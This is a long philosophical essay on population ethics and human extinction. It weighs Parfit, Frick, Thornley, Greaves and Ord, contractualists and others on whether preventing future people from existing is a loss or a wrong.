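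Parfit's comparison depends on how likely the survivors would be to rebuild. Let *r* be that probability, and suppose that peace secures all 500 trillion future lives. The expected loss from the 99 percent war is then 7.92 billion lives plus (1 − *r*) × 500 trillion, and killing the survivors adds 80 million plus *r* × 500 trillion. So even on the total view, the second loss is greater, as Parfit claims, only if *r* is above about one half. If *r* were one in ten, the 99 percent war would already eliminate nine tenths of the future lives in expectation.

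On the total view, nearly all of the loss comes from people who never live, whatever *r* is. They are contingent people, meaning that they exist only if some of us survive. In a Cambridge talk, *Extinction risk and population ethics*, Greaves (2016) contrasts two attitudes to them. On the "dismissive view", which is better supported than its name suggests, extinction is bad only because of the pain and suffering involved, since never coming into existence harms no one. On the "serious view", the missing lives are an astronomical loss, perhaps 100,000 times as large as the gain from making every life 10 percent better for a century.

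### Why a missing life might be no loss

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Most of us judge couples in roughly this way. We don't think a couple has a strong moral reason to have a happy child, but we think they have a very strong reason not to conceive a child who would live in unrelieved agony. The procreation asymmetry also fits these judgements.

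Public policy follows the same pattern. The philosopher John Broome points out that when a safer road saves lives, the people saved go on to have descendants, whose well-being adds up to far more than their own. Yet nobody counts the descendants when valuing the road. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, quotes Broome as still feeling drawn to neutrality after almost fifteen years of arguing against it.

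Rejecting neutrality can also lead to conclusions that are hard to accept. On the total view, a world of excellent lives is always worse than some much larger world in which every life is barely worth living, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley, who rejects neutrality, describes a more demanding version. Everyone on Earth has a wonderful life ahead, but we could wear ourselves down until our lives were barely worth living and so create a great many other people whose lives would be no better. The total view would require us to do this if there were enough of them. It can also require us to create a new happy person rather than help someone who is suffering now.

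Frick tries to explain why neutrality is right, both in his 2014 dissertation and in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He thinks that presentists and necessitarians argue with the total view about the wrong thing. They dispute whose well-being matters, but accept that where well-being matters we should bring about more of it. Other values don't work like this. We have strong reasons to treat one another justly, but no reason to create extra people so that they can treat one another justly too. We have reason to keep our promises, but no reason to make a promise just because we could keep it. His argument that well-being is similar goes roughly as follows:

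1. It matters that a person has well-being only because that person matters.
2. A person matters because of properties she has, such as the capacity to have reasons and choose ends.
3. Only someone who exists has any properties.
4. So a lack of happiness is a moral concern only if there is somebody who lacks it.
5. So if we fail to create a happy person, nothing of moral concern has gone wrong, and her happiness gave us no reason to create her.

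This seems to imply that we also have no reason to avoid creating a miserable person, since she has no properties either if we don't create her. Frick replies that our reason takes the form "if I create someone, make sure her life is at least worth living". We can comply by giving the child a decent life or by having no child. When a decent life is impossible, we can comply only by having no child, which is why we must not create miserable people. When a decent life is possible, both options comply, so we have no reason to prefer having the child. Frick compares this to a climber who needs an oxygen mask on Everest, for whom lacking a mask is a reason to stay at home but owning one is no reason to climb.

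On Frick's account, the 500 trillion people who never live after the 100 percent war are like 500 trillion promises that nobody made. (He does think the survival of humanity matters, but for the sake of humanity's own value and not for the sake of those people.)

*Against conditional beneficence* reports that many philosophers consider this the best defence of the asymmetry, but argues that Frick conflates reasons to act for a particular individual's sake with reasons that apply only if the individual exists. Step 1 makes it plausible that we should want people to be happy for their own sakes, and not as containers for happiness. That doesn't rule out having a reason, for a person's own sake, to give her a happy life in the first place. The promise analogy is also open to doubt, because keeping a promise seems to have no value beyond not breaking it, while a happy life contains things that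 are good for the person living it, not just an absence of misery. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find the account more plausible than its predecessors but raise their own objections.

### Adding someone at 5 or at 2

Broome's main objection to neutrality can be stated with just two people, whom Mogensen calls Afryea and Beom-seok. Suppose Afryea has a well-being of 5 whether we add nobody, add Beom-seok at 5, or add him at 2. If neutrality means that adding a happy person is exactly as good as adding nobody, then adding Beom-seok at 5 and adding him at 2 are each exactly as good as adding nobody, and therefore exactly as good as each other. But adding him at 5 is plainly better, because the same two people exist in both cases, and Beom-seok is better off while Afryea is no worse off.

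This refutes one reading of neutrality. The usual response is that adding a happy person makes the outcome neither better nor worse, but doesn't leave it exactly as good either. Many choices seem to be like this. Someone may find that a career in law is neither better nor worse than one in music, and that a slightly higher salary in law would not make it better. The two careers are then not exactly equal, because if they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better career. Similarly, neither addition of Beom-seok is comparable with adding nobody, but 5 is still better than 2.

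(Some go further and hold that populations of different sizes are never comparable. Greaves answers that a million extremely happy people are clearly better than a million and one extremely miserable ones.)

The drawback of incomparability is that it can cancel out good and bad things that happen to other people, which is why Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". Mogensen shows how this happens using small numbers, and the same reasoning applies to Parfit's wars. Suppose that everyone the war kills has had a lifetime well-being of 30, that survivors of the 99 percent war reach 60, and that the 500 trillion people who come after them have hard lives at 10. The table adds an imaginary third outcome for comparison.

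| Outcome | 7.92 billion people | 80 million people | 500 trillion future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent war | 30 | 30 | Never exist |
| 99 percent war | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Imaginary outcome | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The imaginary outcome is better than the 99 percent war, because the same people exist in both and it has a much higher total, equally shared. But it is not better than the 100 percent war, because it only adds happy people, and neutrality implies that this is no improvement. If the 99 percent war were better than the 100 percent war, the imaginary outcome would have to be better than the 100 percent war too. So the 99 percent war is not better, even though it spares 80 million people who are alive today. This is hard to accept, and it is worse than the dismissive view, under which we could at least count those 80 million.

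Greedy neutrality does answer the worry that Thomas's example of Adam and Abel raises for believers in the procreation asymmetry. The philosopher Nils Holtug similarly argued that these believers should welcome extinction because some future lives will be bad. Mogensen replies that this argument assumes that adding something neutral to something bad must give a bad result, which those who accept incomparability already have good reason to deny. Suppose Afryea is at welfare level 5 and we could add either two people at 1 each, or one at −1 and one at 5. Adding the second pair is better than adding the first, and adding the first is no worse than adding nobody. Adding the second pair is therefore also no worse than adding nobody, even though it includes a bad life.

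Mogensen therefore concludes that the asymmetry does not make extinction desirable. But he also concludes that people who accept the asymmetry may struggle to show that survival is better, even if every future life is well worth living and survival has other advantages, because the neutral lives could cancel those advantages too.

Frick has tried to avoid greedy neutrality by making the value of an outcome depend on what else was available. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Afryea could live alone with a wellbeing of 5, she could have 5 while Beom-seok has 1, or they could both have 4. By the reasoning above, the equal pair is no worse than Afryea alone, even though she loses a unit of wellbeing. Frick's later view is that the unequal pair is no worse than Afryea alone when those are the only two options. If the equal pair is also available, the unequal pair becomes unjust to Beom-seok,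 and therefore worse. The comparisons then no longer combine to show that the equal pair is no worse than Afryea alone, so Frick can say that Afryea alone is the better outcome, as well as better for her.

Mogensen objects that outcomes can also arise without anyone choosing them. If natural causes determine whether the outcome is Afryea alone or the equal pair, no one has any options and the original argument still works. Frick would then have to say that the equal pair is worse than Afryea alone if we bring it about but no worse if it simply happens. This seems odd as a claim about how good the world is, but less odd as a claim about what we may do, since our duties often depend on our options. Defenders of neutrality may therefore do better to talk about duties.

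### Amy, Bobby and the two levers

Thornley's main argument is about duties from the start. He argues that narrow and wide views both have problems because they allow us to choose whether to create a person with a good life.

Suppose we can create either Amy, with a barely good life at 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at 100. On a narrow view we may choose either, since neither is worse off for not existing. Now Thornley adds the possibility of creating both:

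| Option | Amy | Bobby |
|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | Never exists |
| Bobby alone | Never exists | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

If creating Amy alone is still permissible, we may choose an outcome that is worse for the only person in it, even though we could make her ten times better off by also creating someone else with a good life. If creating both is permissible, we may cut Bobby's well-being from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. This is wrong even on the total view, because total well-being would be 20 instead of 100. If creating Bobby alone is the only permissible choice, then adding the option of creating both has made it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong.

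Thornley illustrates this last result with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie over blueberry. When the waiter told him there was also cherry, he changed his order to blueberry.

A defender of the narrow view could accept the result and explain it. Once creating both people is an option, Amy would have a complaint if we left her at 1 when she could have had 10, and we avoid wronging her by creating only Bobby. Thornley answers that this does nothing for Amy, who goes from a good life to no life. That seems a little quick, because when I refuse to make a promise I would break, I do nothing for the person who wanted it, but I still avoid wronging them. The deeper problem is that complaints of this kind arise too easily. Thornley considers a woman in early pregnancy with twins. However she divides her attention, each twin could have had more of it, so each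 will have a complaint. If the complaints count and the twins' good lives do not, she ought to have neither twin.

A wide view avoids the trilemma because it requires us to create Bobby instead of Amy from the beginning. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, gets this result by pairing people across outcomes. Bobby in one outcome counts as the counterpart of Amy in the other, so we compare 100 with 1 as if they were two possible levels of wellbeing for one person. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, takes a different approach, on which the happiness in a possible life can make it permissible to create that life but never makes it required.

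Thornley tests wide views by splitting the choice into two stages. We first decide, irreversibly, whether to create Amy at welfare level 1, and then whether to create Bobby at level 100. Since each choice is between a good life and nobody, we should be free to choose either option each time. But if we create Amy and then decline to create Bobby, we produce the same outcome for them that a wide view forbids when we choose between them in a single decision.

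Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby. If someone lashes them together, we must pull both or neither, so we are choosing between Amy and Bobby. He then argues:

1. On a wide view, it is wrong to pull both levers when they are lashed together.
2. Whether someone has lashed them together makes no moral difference, so it is also wrong to pull them one after the other.
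3. So anyone who has pulled the left lever must not pull the right one.
4. Whether we pulled the left lever in the past makes no moral difference to whether we may pull the right one now.
5. So nobody may pull the right lever, which means that we must create Bobby.

Wide views are supposed to leave us free not to create Bobby, so their defenders have to reject some part of the argument. The philosopher Olle Risberg suggested rejecting step 2, because lashing the levers together removes the options of creating both people or neither. Thornley replies with a case involving four buttons: one creates Amy alone, one Bobby alone, one both and one neither. Risberg's suggestion implies that we may press the button for Amy alone even though we could press the button for Bobby alone instead, which few people attracted to a wide view would want to accept.

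Rejecting step 4 is more promising. What we did in the past often affects what we must do now, as when we have made a promise, and some decision theorists think that a rational person should settle on a plan and stick to it. A couple who create Amy while intending never to have Bobby have carried out a bad plan, even if each step would have been innocent by itself. Thornley grants that the past can matter in other cases, but he asks for whose sake a couple who had Amy decades ago must now have Bobby. It can't be for Amy's, because having Bobby wouldn't change how good her life is. It could be for Bobby's, but his life would be just as good if Amy had never existed.

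Letting past choices matter can also lead to awkward prohibitions. Suppose a friend once declined to have a child whose life would have been even happier than that of the child she could have now. A strict wide view would forbid her to have a child now, however wonderful its life would be.

This seems to me less of a problem for wide views than for narrow ones. A government choosing between Depletion and Conservation chooses between whole populations at once, as it would if the levers were tied together, so the problem about timing seldom arises. But even wide views don't require us to prevent extinction for the sake of people who would otherwise never live.

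Thornley offers a much simpler example. Suppose that everyone alive will have a wonderful life whatever happens, but there will be no later generations unless one person accepts the small pain of a scratched finger. Views that forbid harming existing people in order to add happy ones imply that the scratch is wrong. More lenient views allow it but do not require it. Most people will find both verdicts hard to believe, although for some the reason may be the loss of art, science and culture, which Thornley asks us to set aside.

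In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT 2024), Thornley says that if person-affecting views are true, the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as it can with its donations, probably spends far too much on existential risk. If they are false, he says, the world probably spends far too little. His arguments support the second conclusion less directly than the first half of his paper might suggest. They would show that we must create happy people when no one loses anything by it, and perhaps when someone gets a scratch. Parfit's comparison requires the missing lives to count in proportion to their number, which the case of Amy and Bobby does not establish.

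### Splitting Anna

Thornley's other argument aims to take away a possible reason to prefer person-affecting views, which is that they avoid the total view's worst implications, such as the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument uses a thought experiment of Parfit's in which surgeons divide someone's brain and put each half into an exact copy of her body.

Without the operation, the patient, Anna, will have a life with a well-being of 80. With it, she will have 70 before the split, and the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, will each have 100 afterwards. Someone who holds a person-affecting view has to decide whether Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose happiness gives us no reason to create them.

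If Lefty and Righty are both extra, only Anna's own 80 and 70 count, so we have no reason to operate and perhaps a duty not to. Yet the operation seems good for Anna. As Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" If only the left half of her brain survived, she would plausibly live on as Lefty, and Righty's survival doesn't make that any worse.

Lefty and Righty are alike in every relevant way, so we can't treat just one of them as extra. Counting each at half weight doesn't help either. Suppose the operation gives Anna 10 before the split, and Lefty and Righty 60 each. At half weight the total is 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 Anna would have without the operation, so on this method we should not operate. Thornley argues that the operation would still be better for Anna. An operation that led to 10 for Anna, 90 for Lefty and 10 for Righty would be better for her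 than 80, because her own 10 and Lefty's 90 already add up to 100. Two lives at 60 would be even better for her than one at 90 and one at 10.

The remaining possibility is that neither is extra. In that case their happiness counts in full, and the total view's problems return in a new form. We might have to split a population of people with wonderful lives into an enormous number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Or imagine that humans reproduce by splitting, and that the future could contain 10<sup>17</sup> wonderful stretches of life if humanity avoids extinction. Eight billion people would then have to give up almost everything good in their lives to raise the chance of that future by about eight in a hundred million, since 8 × 10<sup>9</sup> divided by 10<sup>17</sup> is 8 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. (Thornley's own figure is ten times higher, apparently through a slip.)

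The best reply is that these sacrifices are less objectionable than the originals because the people who make them also benefit. Anna survives as Lefty and Righty, whereas I don't survive as a stranger born in the year 3000. Thornley admits that he has no further argument about the extinction case, and says only that he would take little comfort in the thought that he might be the one to enjoy the far future. Many people would take a good deal of comfort in it, and they have a principled reason to. We let people undergo painful treatment for their own later benefit but don't force it on them to benefit others. Thornley's case is stronger where splitting one person means leaving another to suffer, because the sufferer doesn't benefit.

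### Giving the total view some credence

In her 2016 talk, Greaves considered three ways to make neutrality precise: that adding people leaves an outcome equally good, that it makes the outcome incomparable with the original, and that only present people matter. The last implies that a blissful future is no better than a hellish one. She rejected all three and concluded that there is no coherent person-affecting ranking of outcomes, that the total view is the front-runner, and that reducing extinction risk, even slightly, is extremely important. Her survey *Population axiology*, published the following year, is more guarded. In it, she finds serious objections to every theory and cites proofs that no theory can satisfy all of our most compelling intuitions, so we have to choose which to give up.

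Someone who remains unsure still has to decide what to do about nuclear weapons. In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord consider the proposal that we should treat uncertainty about ethics as we treat uncertainty about facts. Under this proposal, which they call the expected moral value approach, we multiply how much is at stake according to each theory by our credence in that theory (how likely we think it is to be true), then add up the results.

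They compare the total view with a person-affecting view that counts only existing people. Suppose humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion new people in each century, for a total of 70 trillion future lives. The present generation could lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1 percent of everyone's lifetime well-being. On the total view, the reduction is worth 700 million lives in expectation and the sacrifice is equivalent to losing seven million, so the net gain is 693 million. On the person-affecting view, the sacrifice is a net loss equivalent to seven million lives, leaving aside the present people whom the reduction might save. Since 693 million is 99 times seven million, we should make the sacrifice so long as our credence in the total view is more than about 1 percent of our credence in the person-affecting view.

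The imbalance grows with the size of the future. If we doubled the number of future lives, the stakes on the total view would roughly double, while the stakes on the person-affecting view would stay the same. Greaves and Ord call this "overpowering", and they show that it also happens to several other theories, including the view that only average well-being matters. However low our credence in the total view is, provided it isn't zero, some future is large enough for the total view to settle the matter. (They add that a relative of the total view, on which a life must reach some positive level before adding it is an improvement, may take control instead. If future lives fell below that level, it would favour extinction.)

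Critics find this unfair to the other theories. Someone who is 98 percent sure that nobody loses anything by never existing would still have to act as if 70 trillion people might, merely because so much is at stake if the theory she rejects is true. A theory could then gain influence because it implies higher stakes, without being any more plausible. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that the method can go badly wrong. They mention the idea that setting cats on fire for fun is enormously good, which deserves almost no credence and certainly shouldn't govern our actions. They also discuss Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger promises an unimaginably large reward for your wallet. If the reward is big enough, multiplying it by your tiny credence that he is telling the truth implies that you should hand over the wallet.

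Greaves and Ord respond that extinction risk is more like home insurance. We insure our houses although we think the chance of a fire is well under 1 percent, and nobody considers that a trick. They think an honest inquirer should have at least about 1 percent credence in the total view or its close relatives, because many philosophers hold these views and the alternatives have serious problems. This is a reasonable answer for moderate credences and moderate numbers. But at any credence in the total view above zero, the same method commits us to acting on something very close to the Repugnant Conclusion, and Greaves and Ord accept that some readers will reasonably reject the method because of such results.

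It is also unclear how to put the theories on a common scale. If four people each have a welfare of 50 and sixteen others each have 25, the smaller group's average is higher by 25 and the larger group's total is higher by 200. With equal credence in each theory, the larger group seems to win easily. But a believer in averages could measure in units a million times smaller, so that the difference becomes 25 million and the smaller group wins. For the extinction example, Greaves and Ord assume that both theories give the same value to a benefit for an existing person. An alternative is to adjust the scales until every theory has, in some sense, equal influence. That makes overpowering much harder, though they find that it can still occur on some versions of this approach.

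The calculation also leaves out the best form of neutrality, the view that adding happy people makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. To keep the mathematics manageable, Greaves and Ord set aside theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, so someone who holds this view has no number to enter, and there is no agreed way to include it.

Large numbers of future lives don't always favour survival. On negative utilitarianism, an outcome is worse the more suffering it contains, so the stakes grow with every future life, as they do on the total view. Suppose that future lives contain 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering on average. Someone with 10 percent credence in the total view and 60 percent in negative utilitarianism would count 0.1 × (60 − 10), or 5, in favour of each life, and 0.6 × 10, or 6, against it. Mogensen notes that few philosophers now take negative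 utilitarianism seriously, so these credences are unusual. But on the expected moral value approach, anyone who had them should let humanity die out, and the case for doing so would be stronger the longer humanity's future might have been.

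## A world in which everyone stops having children

The deaths in a war that kills everyone are reason enough to condemn it. To test whether preventing future people from existing is also wrong, we need a case with no early deaths and no force. Suppose every adult freely decides to have no more children. Everyone alive has a full and comfortable life, and a little over a century later the last person dies of old age.

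Parfit begins his last paper with a more tempting version. In it, we discover a way to live for a thousand years that makes us unable to have children, and everyone chooses it. Parfit thinks that this choice would probably make things very much worse, and that it would be wrong. If he is right, we need to explain either who is wronged or how an act can be wrong when it wrongs nobody.

### Going extinct and being extinct

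The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, a process that people live through, from being extinct, the state that follows. On what Greaves calls the dismissive view, only going extinct can be bad, whereas on the serious view being extinct is a further loss. The two views disagree about a world in which everyone stops having children, because going extinct this way hurts hardly anyone. On the dismissive view, voluntary extinction would not be wrong.

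If everyone stopped having children, the last generation might still suffer, because they would reach old age with no younger nurses, farmers or electricians to look after them. In *A good exit*, the philosopher Toby Handfield argues that this gives us a reason to prevent the hardship, not to prolong the species. The objection would disappear if the last generation could arrange a comfortable old age. Otherwise, having children would only pass the problem on, since some generation must eventually be the last.

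### The people who never live

In 2017 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher at the University of Western Ontario, considered four reasons why it might be wrong to cause or allow extinction:

1. It would prevent a great many happy people from existing.
2. It would end the only intelligent life we know of, along with its civilisation and knowledge.
3. It would cause existing people pain or early death.
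4. It would cause existing people psychological suffering, such as despair at having no future to work for.

Finneron-Burns is a contractualist and, like Kumar, follows Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. As Beard and Kaczmarek explain, Scanlon allows only objections based on an individual's own reasons, so the impersonal value of something is not enough. The loss of civilisation therefore counts only where it makes somebody's life go worse. Finneron-Burns also excludes the happy people who would never exist, which leaves only the physical and psychological suffering of people who do exist. In the childless world nobody dies early, and people who chose it freely may not be distressed by it, so her account gives us little reason to call it wrong.

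Her main argument for excluding people who never exist is that we wrong someone by failing to take their interests into account. If we follow a principle that permits us not to create a certain person, that person never exists, so they bear no burden and nobody is in a position to object.

One reply is that we can wrong people without burdening them. In Kumar's example, a speeding driver wrongs a child he passes even though he luckily misses her. Finneron-Burns accepts that a principle can wrong whoever might occupy a certain position, but she denies that existence itself can be one of the interests attached to a position. Another reply treats never existing as equivalent to a life with a well-being of zero, so that failing to create a happy person is as bad for her as reducing her well-being to zero. Beard and Kaczmarek reject this because nearly everything we do affects who is born. On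 this view, someone who was never born would have a powerful objection to almost any principle, including one that allowed us to catch a later bus.

They prefer an idea from Parfit's last paper, that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. Parfit calls this an existential benefit. Many philosophers assume that something benefits us only if the alternative would have been worse for us. Parfit replies that only some goodness is comparative. How good a football team is, for example, depends on how it does against other teams. But most of the good things in life, such as friendship, are good in themselves, and so is a happy life.

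Parfit supports this with the example of Sam, who will have fifty years of suffering if we create him. Creating Sam would clearly be bad for him, even though he wouldn't exist to be better off if we didn't. If creating someone can be bad for him in this sense, he argues, creating someone else can be good for her. We might have stronger reasons not to harm people than to benefit them, but that would only be a difference of degree.

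Beard and Kaczmarek use this idea to answer Finneron-Burns. They argue that she considers only people's interest in avoiding burdens, but people also have an interest in receiving benefits. If we adopt a principle that allows everyone to stop having children, we ignore the interests of people who would be glad to be alive under a different principle. Their reasons count against the principle, and we don't have to imagine someone complaining in a world where no one exists.

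She also argues, following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, that existence is a precondition for having interests rather than an interest itself. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that what matters to people is the kind of life they will have, not existence as such, which is why existing can be against Sam's interests. She also worries that the good of existence might outweigh any burden on us, so that nearly everything we do would wrong somebody we could have created instead. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that existential benefits may give people a different and weaker kind of claim, so we can still give priority to people who exist.

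Parfit's thousand-year lives show how much the weights matter. Suppose the treatment gives eight billion people 900 extra years each, or 7.2 trillion years, and prevents 500 trillion future people from living for 70 years each, or 35,000 trillion years. Even if a year of life for someone who would otherwise never exist counts for a thousandth as much as an extra year for someone already alive, the loss is equivalent to 35 trillion years, almost five times what the living gain.

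But Scanlon's contractualism compares one individual's objection with another's rather than adding up the years. If we banned the treatment, each living person would lose 900 years. If we allowed it, each possible person would lose only 70, and that loss counts for less. The living would have the stronger objection however many possible people there were. So even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right that possible people have claims, contractualism may still permit the thousand-year lives. Possible people's claims would be stronger against people who stopped having children on a whim.

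It is also doubtful that these claims amount to a wrong. Parfit makes a good case that a happy life is good for the person who has it. But if we create Sam, a real person will have a complaint, whereas if we don't create a happy child, no one has gone without anything. Parfit says only that the child would have had reason to be grateful to us. Passing up a chance to earn someone's gratitude may be a failure to do good, but showing that it wrongs her takes a further argument. Beard and Kaczmarek admit that nothing they say would force a reluctant contractualist to agree, though they do show that contractualists can count possible people if they want to.

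### The last generation's stake in the future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks a childless world would be very bad for the people living in it. In *Death and the Afterlife* he considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler expects many people would lose heart. There would be little point in starting research into a cure for cancer that might take fifty years to find. Even activities that don't aim at the future, such as writing history or playing music, might seem empty. He believes this reaction would be rational, since much of what we value now depends on there being people after us who value similar things.

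Handfield considers this loss the most powerful reason we have to prolong the species. He represents the well-being of generation *i* as

*w*<sub>i</sub>(*n*) = *p*<sub>i</sub> + *s*<sub>i</sub>(*n*),

where *n* is the number of generations there will ever be, *p*<sub>i</sub> stands for the goods that generation *i* produces and enjoys by itself, and *s*<sub>i</sub>(*n*) for what it gains when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose that every generation has 60 units of its own goods and gains 5 more from each of the next four generations. If we are the last generation, we have 60. If four more generations follow us, we have 80, and they have 75, 70, 65 and 60.

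Some generation has to suffer the misfortune of being the last. The British philosopher James Lenman infers that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference when this happens. Handfield points out that delaying it would still benefit us and make no one worse off, because the people who came last instead of us would otherwise never have existed.

This gives us a reason to want descendants, but not a great many of them. Handfield assumes that our projects need to continue for a substantial but finite time after we die. In the example, we gain nothing from a fifth generation, let alone from the ten million years that Sagan had in mind. Humanity might still last that long if each generation had the same reason to want successors, but the length of that possible future does not increase the loss we would suffer by stopping now.

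The other limitation is that people who knowingly make their own lives less meaningful don't usually wrong anybody, so if everyone really agrees to the childless world, they have chosen the loss Scheffler describes. The loss becomes a wrong when someone imposes it on others. Children too young to be asked would have a serious complaint if they grew up to find that they were the last generation, and so would anyone a chemical company had knowingly made infertile.

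### Wasting the sacrifices of the dead

Kaczmarek and Beard think that if everyone stopped having children, we would wrong the dead, who cannot consent. In their main example, Jeff needs a liver transplant, and a stranger called Michael gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. He seems to have wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice. Past generations also made great sacrifices that benefit us, and we could waste those by letting humanity die out. This argument is meant to persuade even people who think that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone who exists at some time, since the dead did exist.

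Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument assumes without support that creating people benefits them. She also doubts that we can betray someone's trust without having agreed to anything. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they haven't betrayed you.

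In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray your trust, but may be justified if they badly want the kitchen. They add that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so there is no point at which we have done enough to make it worthwhile. In their view, whether we have an obligation depends on how much more worthwhile we could make the sacrifice, how much we would have to give up, and how well the burden fits with what we are already inclined to take on. On existential benefits, they point out that we are grateful to people like Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who helped to avert nuclear war, even though many of us would never have been born if the war had happened. This gratitude makes sense if our lives are good for us.

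The gratitude example is a good one, but the duty to the dead still seems too weak to condemn the childless world. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that the dead can't oblige us to sacrifice more than they did, or to live in a way that conflicts with our own idea of a good life. Raising a child is a large burden, and many people's idea of a good life doesn't include it.

Most past sacrifices also had more immediate aims. A mother who went hungry in the Irish famine so that her daughter could eat got what she wanted if the daughter lived. Kaczmarek and Beard could answer that our duty depends on the good we can do with a past sacrifice, not on what the giver hoped for. But then someone who sees nothing good in adding more generations can deny that ceasing to have children wastes the sacrifice.

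### Humanity's own value

Frick thinks that we have no reason to add happy people for their own sakes, but he still wants to explain why we should keep humanity going. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not just for its usefulness to anyone. He mentions our capacity for language and rational thought, our sensitivity to moral reasons, our art, music and science, and our sense of history. He thinks the right response to something with such value is to sustain it, as we would a great work of art.

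Frick adds that protecting a thing doesn't commit us to wanting more of it, so he thinks our reason to prolong humanity is not a reason to make its population larger. If the point of avoiding extinction were to create as many happy people as possible, it would be just as good for trillions of people to live all at once and then die out as for the same number to live over millions of years.

Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues against Frick that humanity differs from a monument because humans die. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes, but a forest survives only if new trees replace the old ones. If humanity is just the collection of human beings, we could respect its value without creating more people, and humanity would still die out. If humanity is something more than that collection, Frick has to explain how it could continue without new people.

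Frick seems able to answer this. A forester has reason to plant new trees so that the forest survives, and needn't believe that every extra tree makes the world better. Frick can likewise want enough children to be born for humanity to continue, and be neutral about any beyond that.

It is harder to say what exactly has the value. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman, a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason, and a world where every life is wretched. The species survives each time, but most of what Frick admires is gone. Frick agrees that mere survival is not enough. In an example that Kaczmarek and Beard quote, he imagines each generation dying without trace before the next is born, so that humans continue to exist but have no traditions and no relationships between parents and children. But Finneron-Burns points out that if the value lies in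 our capacities and culture, successors of another species could carry it on. Frick's reason would then no longer require human beings to survive.

Handfield doubts that a longer history is better in itself. He imagines two populations, one about the size of New York's that dies out fairly soon, and one about the size of Swindon's that lasts far longer. Over time, the same total number of people live in each, and every life in one is matched by an equally good life in the other. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history. He also imagines that a meteorite is about to kill everyone, and that we could preserve the contents of the Uffizi Gallery for some time after our extinction if one person first suffered a painful kick in the shins. He doesn't think preserving the art would justify the kick.

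The Uffizi example doesn't count against Frick's view, because he values a living culture rather than the objects it leaves behind. The two populations are a bigger problem for him. He must either explain why the longer history is better even though nobody in it has a better life, or accept that a few busy centuries might be enough.

### A generation that uses everything up

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell challenges the view that voluntary extinction would not be wrong with an example. A generation sterilises itself and uses up all the planet's resources before its last members die, because this makes them happier. Chappell finds it hard to believe that this generation has no moral reason to give up any of its comforts, or that a future utopia is no better than a barren rock. Both would follow if we had no reason to want happy people to exist in the future. He thinks we have strong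 reasons to care about people who exist or will exist anyway, and weaker, impersonal reasons to bring further good lives into existence. The weaker reasons can still add up to a great deal when so many lives are at stake.

Part of our reaction may be to the plundering. If the same generation stopped having children but left the forests standing and the rivers clean for the other animals, its choice would seem less repulsive, so Chappell's original example probably overstates how much we care about the missing people. But it would still seem selfish to give up a utopia that could have lasted millions of years for the sake of slightly more comfort.

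Parfit explains how this could be wrong although nobody is wronged. He proposes that it is wrong to make things go much worse when we had an alternative that was worse for no one, violated no one's rights and had no other moral flaw. The principle doesn't settle Chappell's case, because the generation in it would lose some comfort by leaving room for successors. But if it is true, an act can be wrong without a victim, and the remaining question is how much the generation should give up. Someone who thinks that every wrong must have a victim will reject the principle, and has to accept that the generation would do nothing wrong by choosing the barren rock, even if it could choose utopia without giving anything up.

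### When it might be right to stop

None of these reasons for continuing would hold forever. Handfield argues that if humanity survives long enough, it will probably reach a point where it ought to end. The Earth will become too hot to live on long before the Sun swells and engulfs it in about five billion years. People who escaped to other stars would eventually face the same problem, and in the end there won't be enough usable energy anywhere, so at some point every life still to come will be wretched.

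The last generations might still want children to carry on their projects. In Handfield's model, suppose one more generation would add 5 units to its parents' well-being but have −40 units of its own. The parents would have a reason to create it, but from an impartial point of view it would be better if they didn't. Handfield calls this a tragic conflict, and he suspects that the people involved would be slow to recognise it because extinction would be so bad for them.

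He deliberately assumes that adding good lives makes the world better, because this assumption most strongly supports survival. Even on this assumption, it is better not to add lives that are bad enough. Appeals to human achievement don't always favor survival either. The philosopher Thomas Hurka suggests that Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last two fights, and someone who thinks of humanity in this way might prefer it to end before a long decline.

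This doesn't justify the childless world today. Handfield says that a few bad generations, or even twenty, would not be enough to justify it, because later ones might flourish and make up for them. Climate change and nuclear war could make life very hard, but humanity would have some chance of outlasting either. His argument does show that any duty to keep humanity going depends on how well people are likely to live.

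### Why nobody has to have a child

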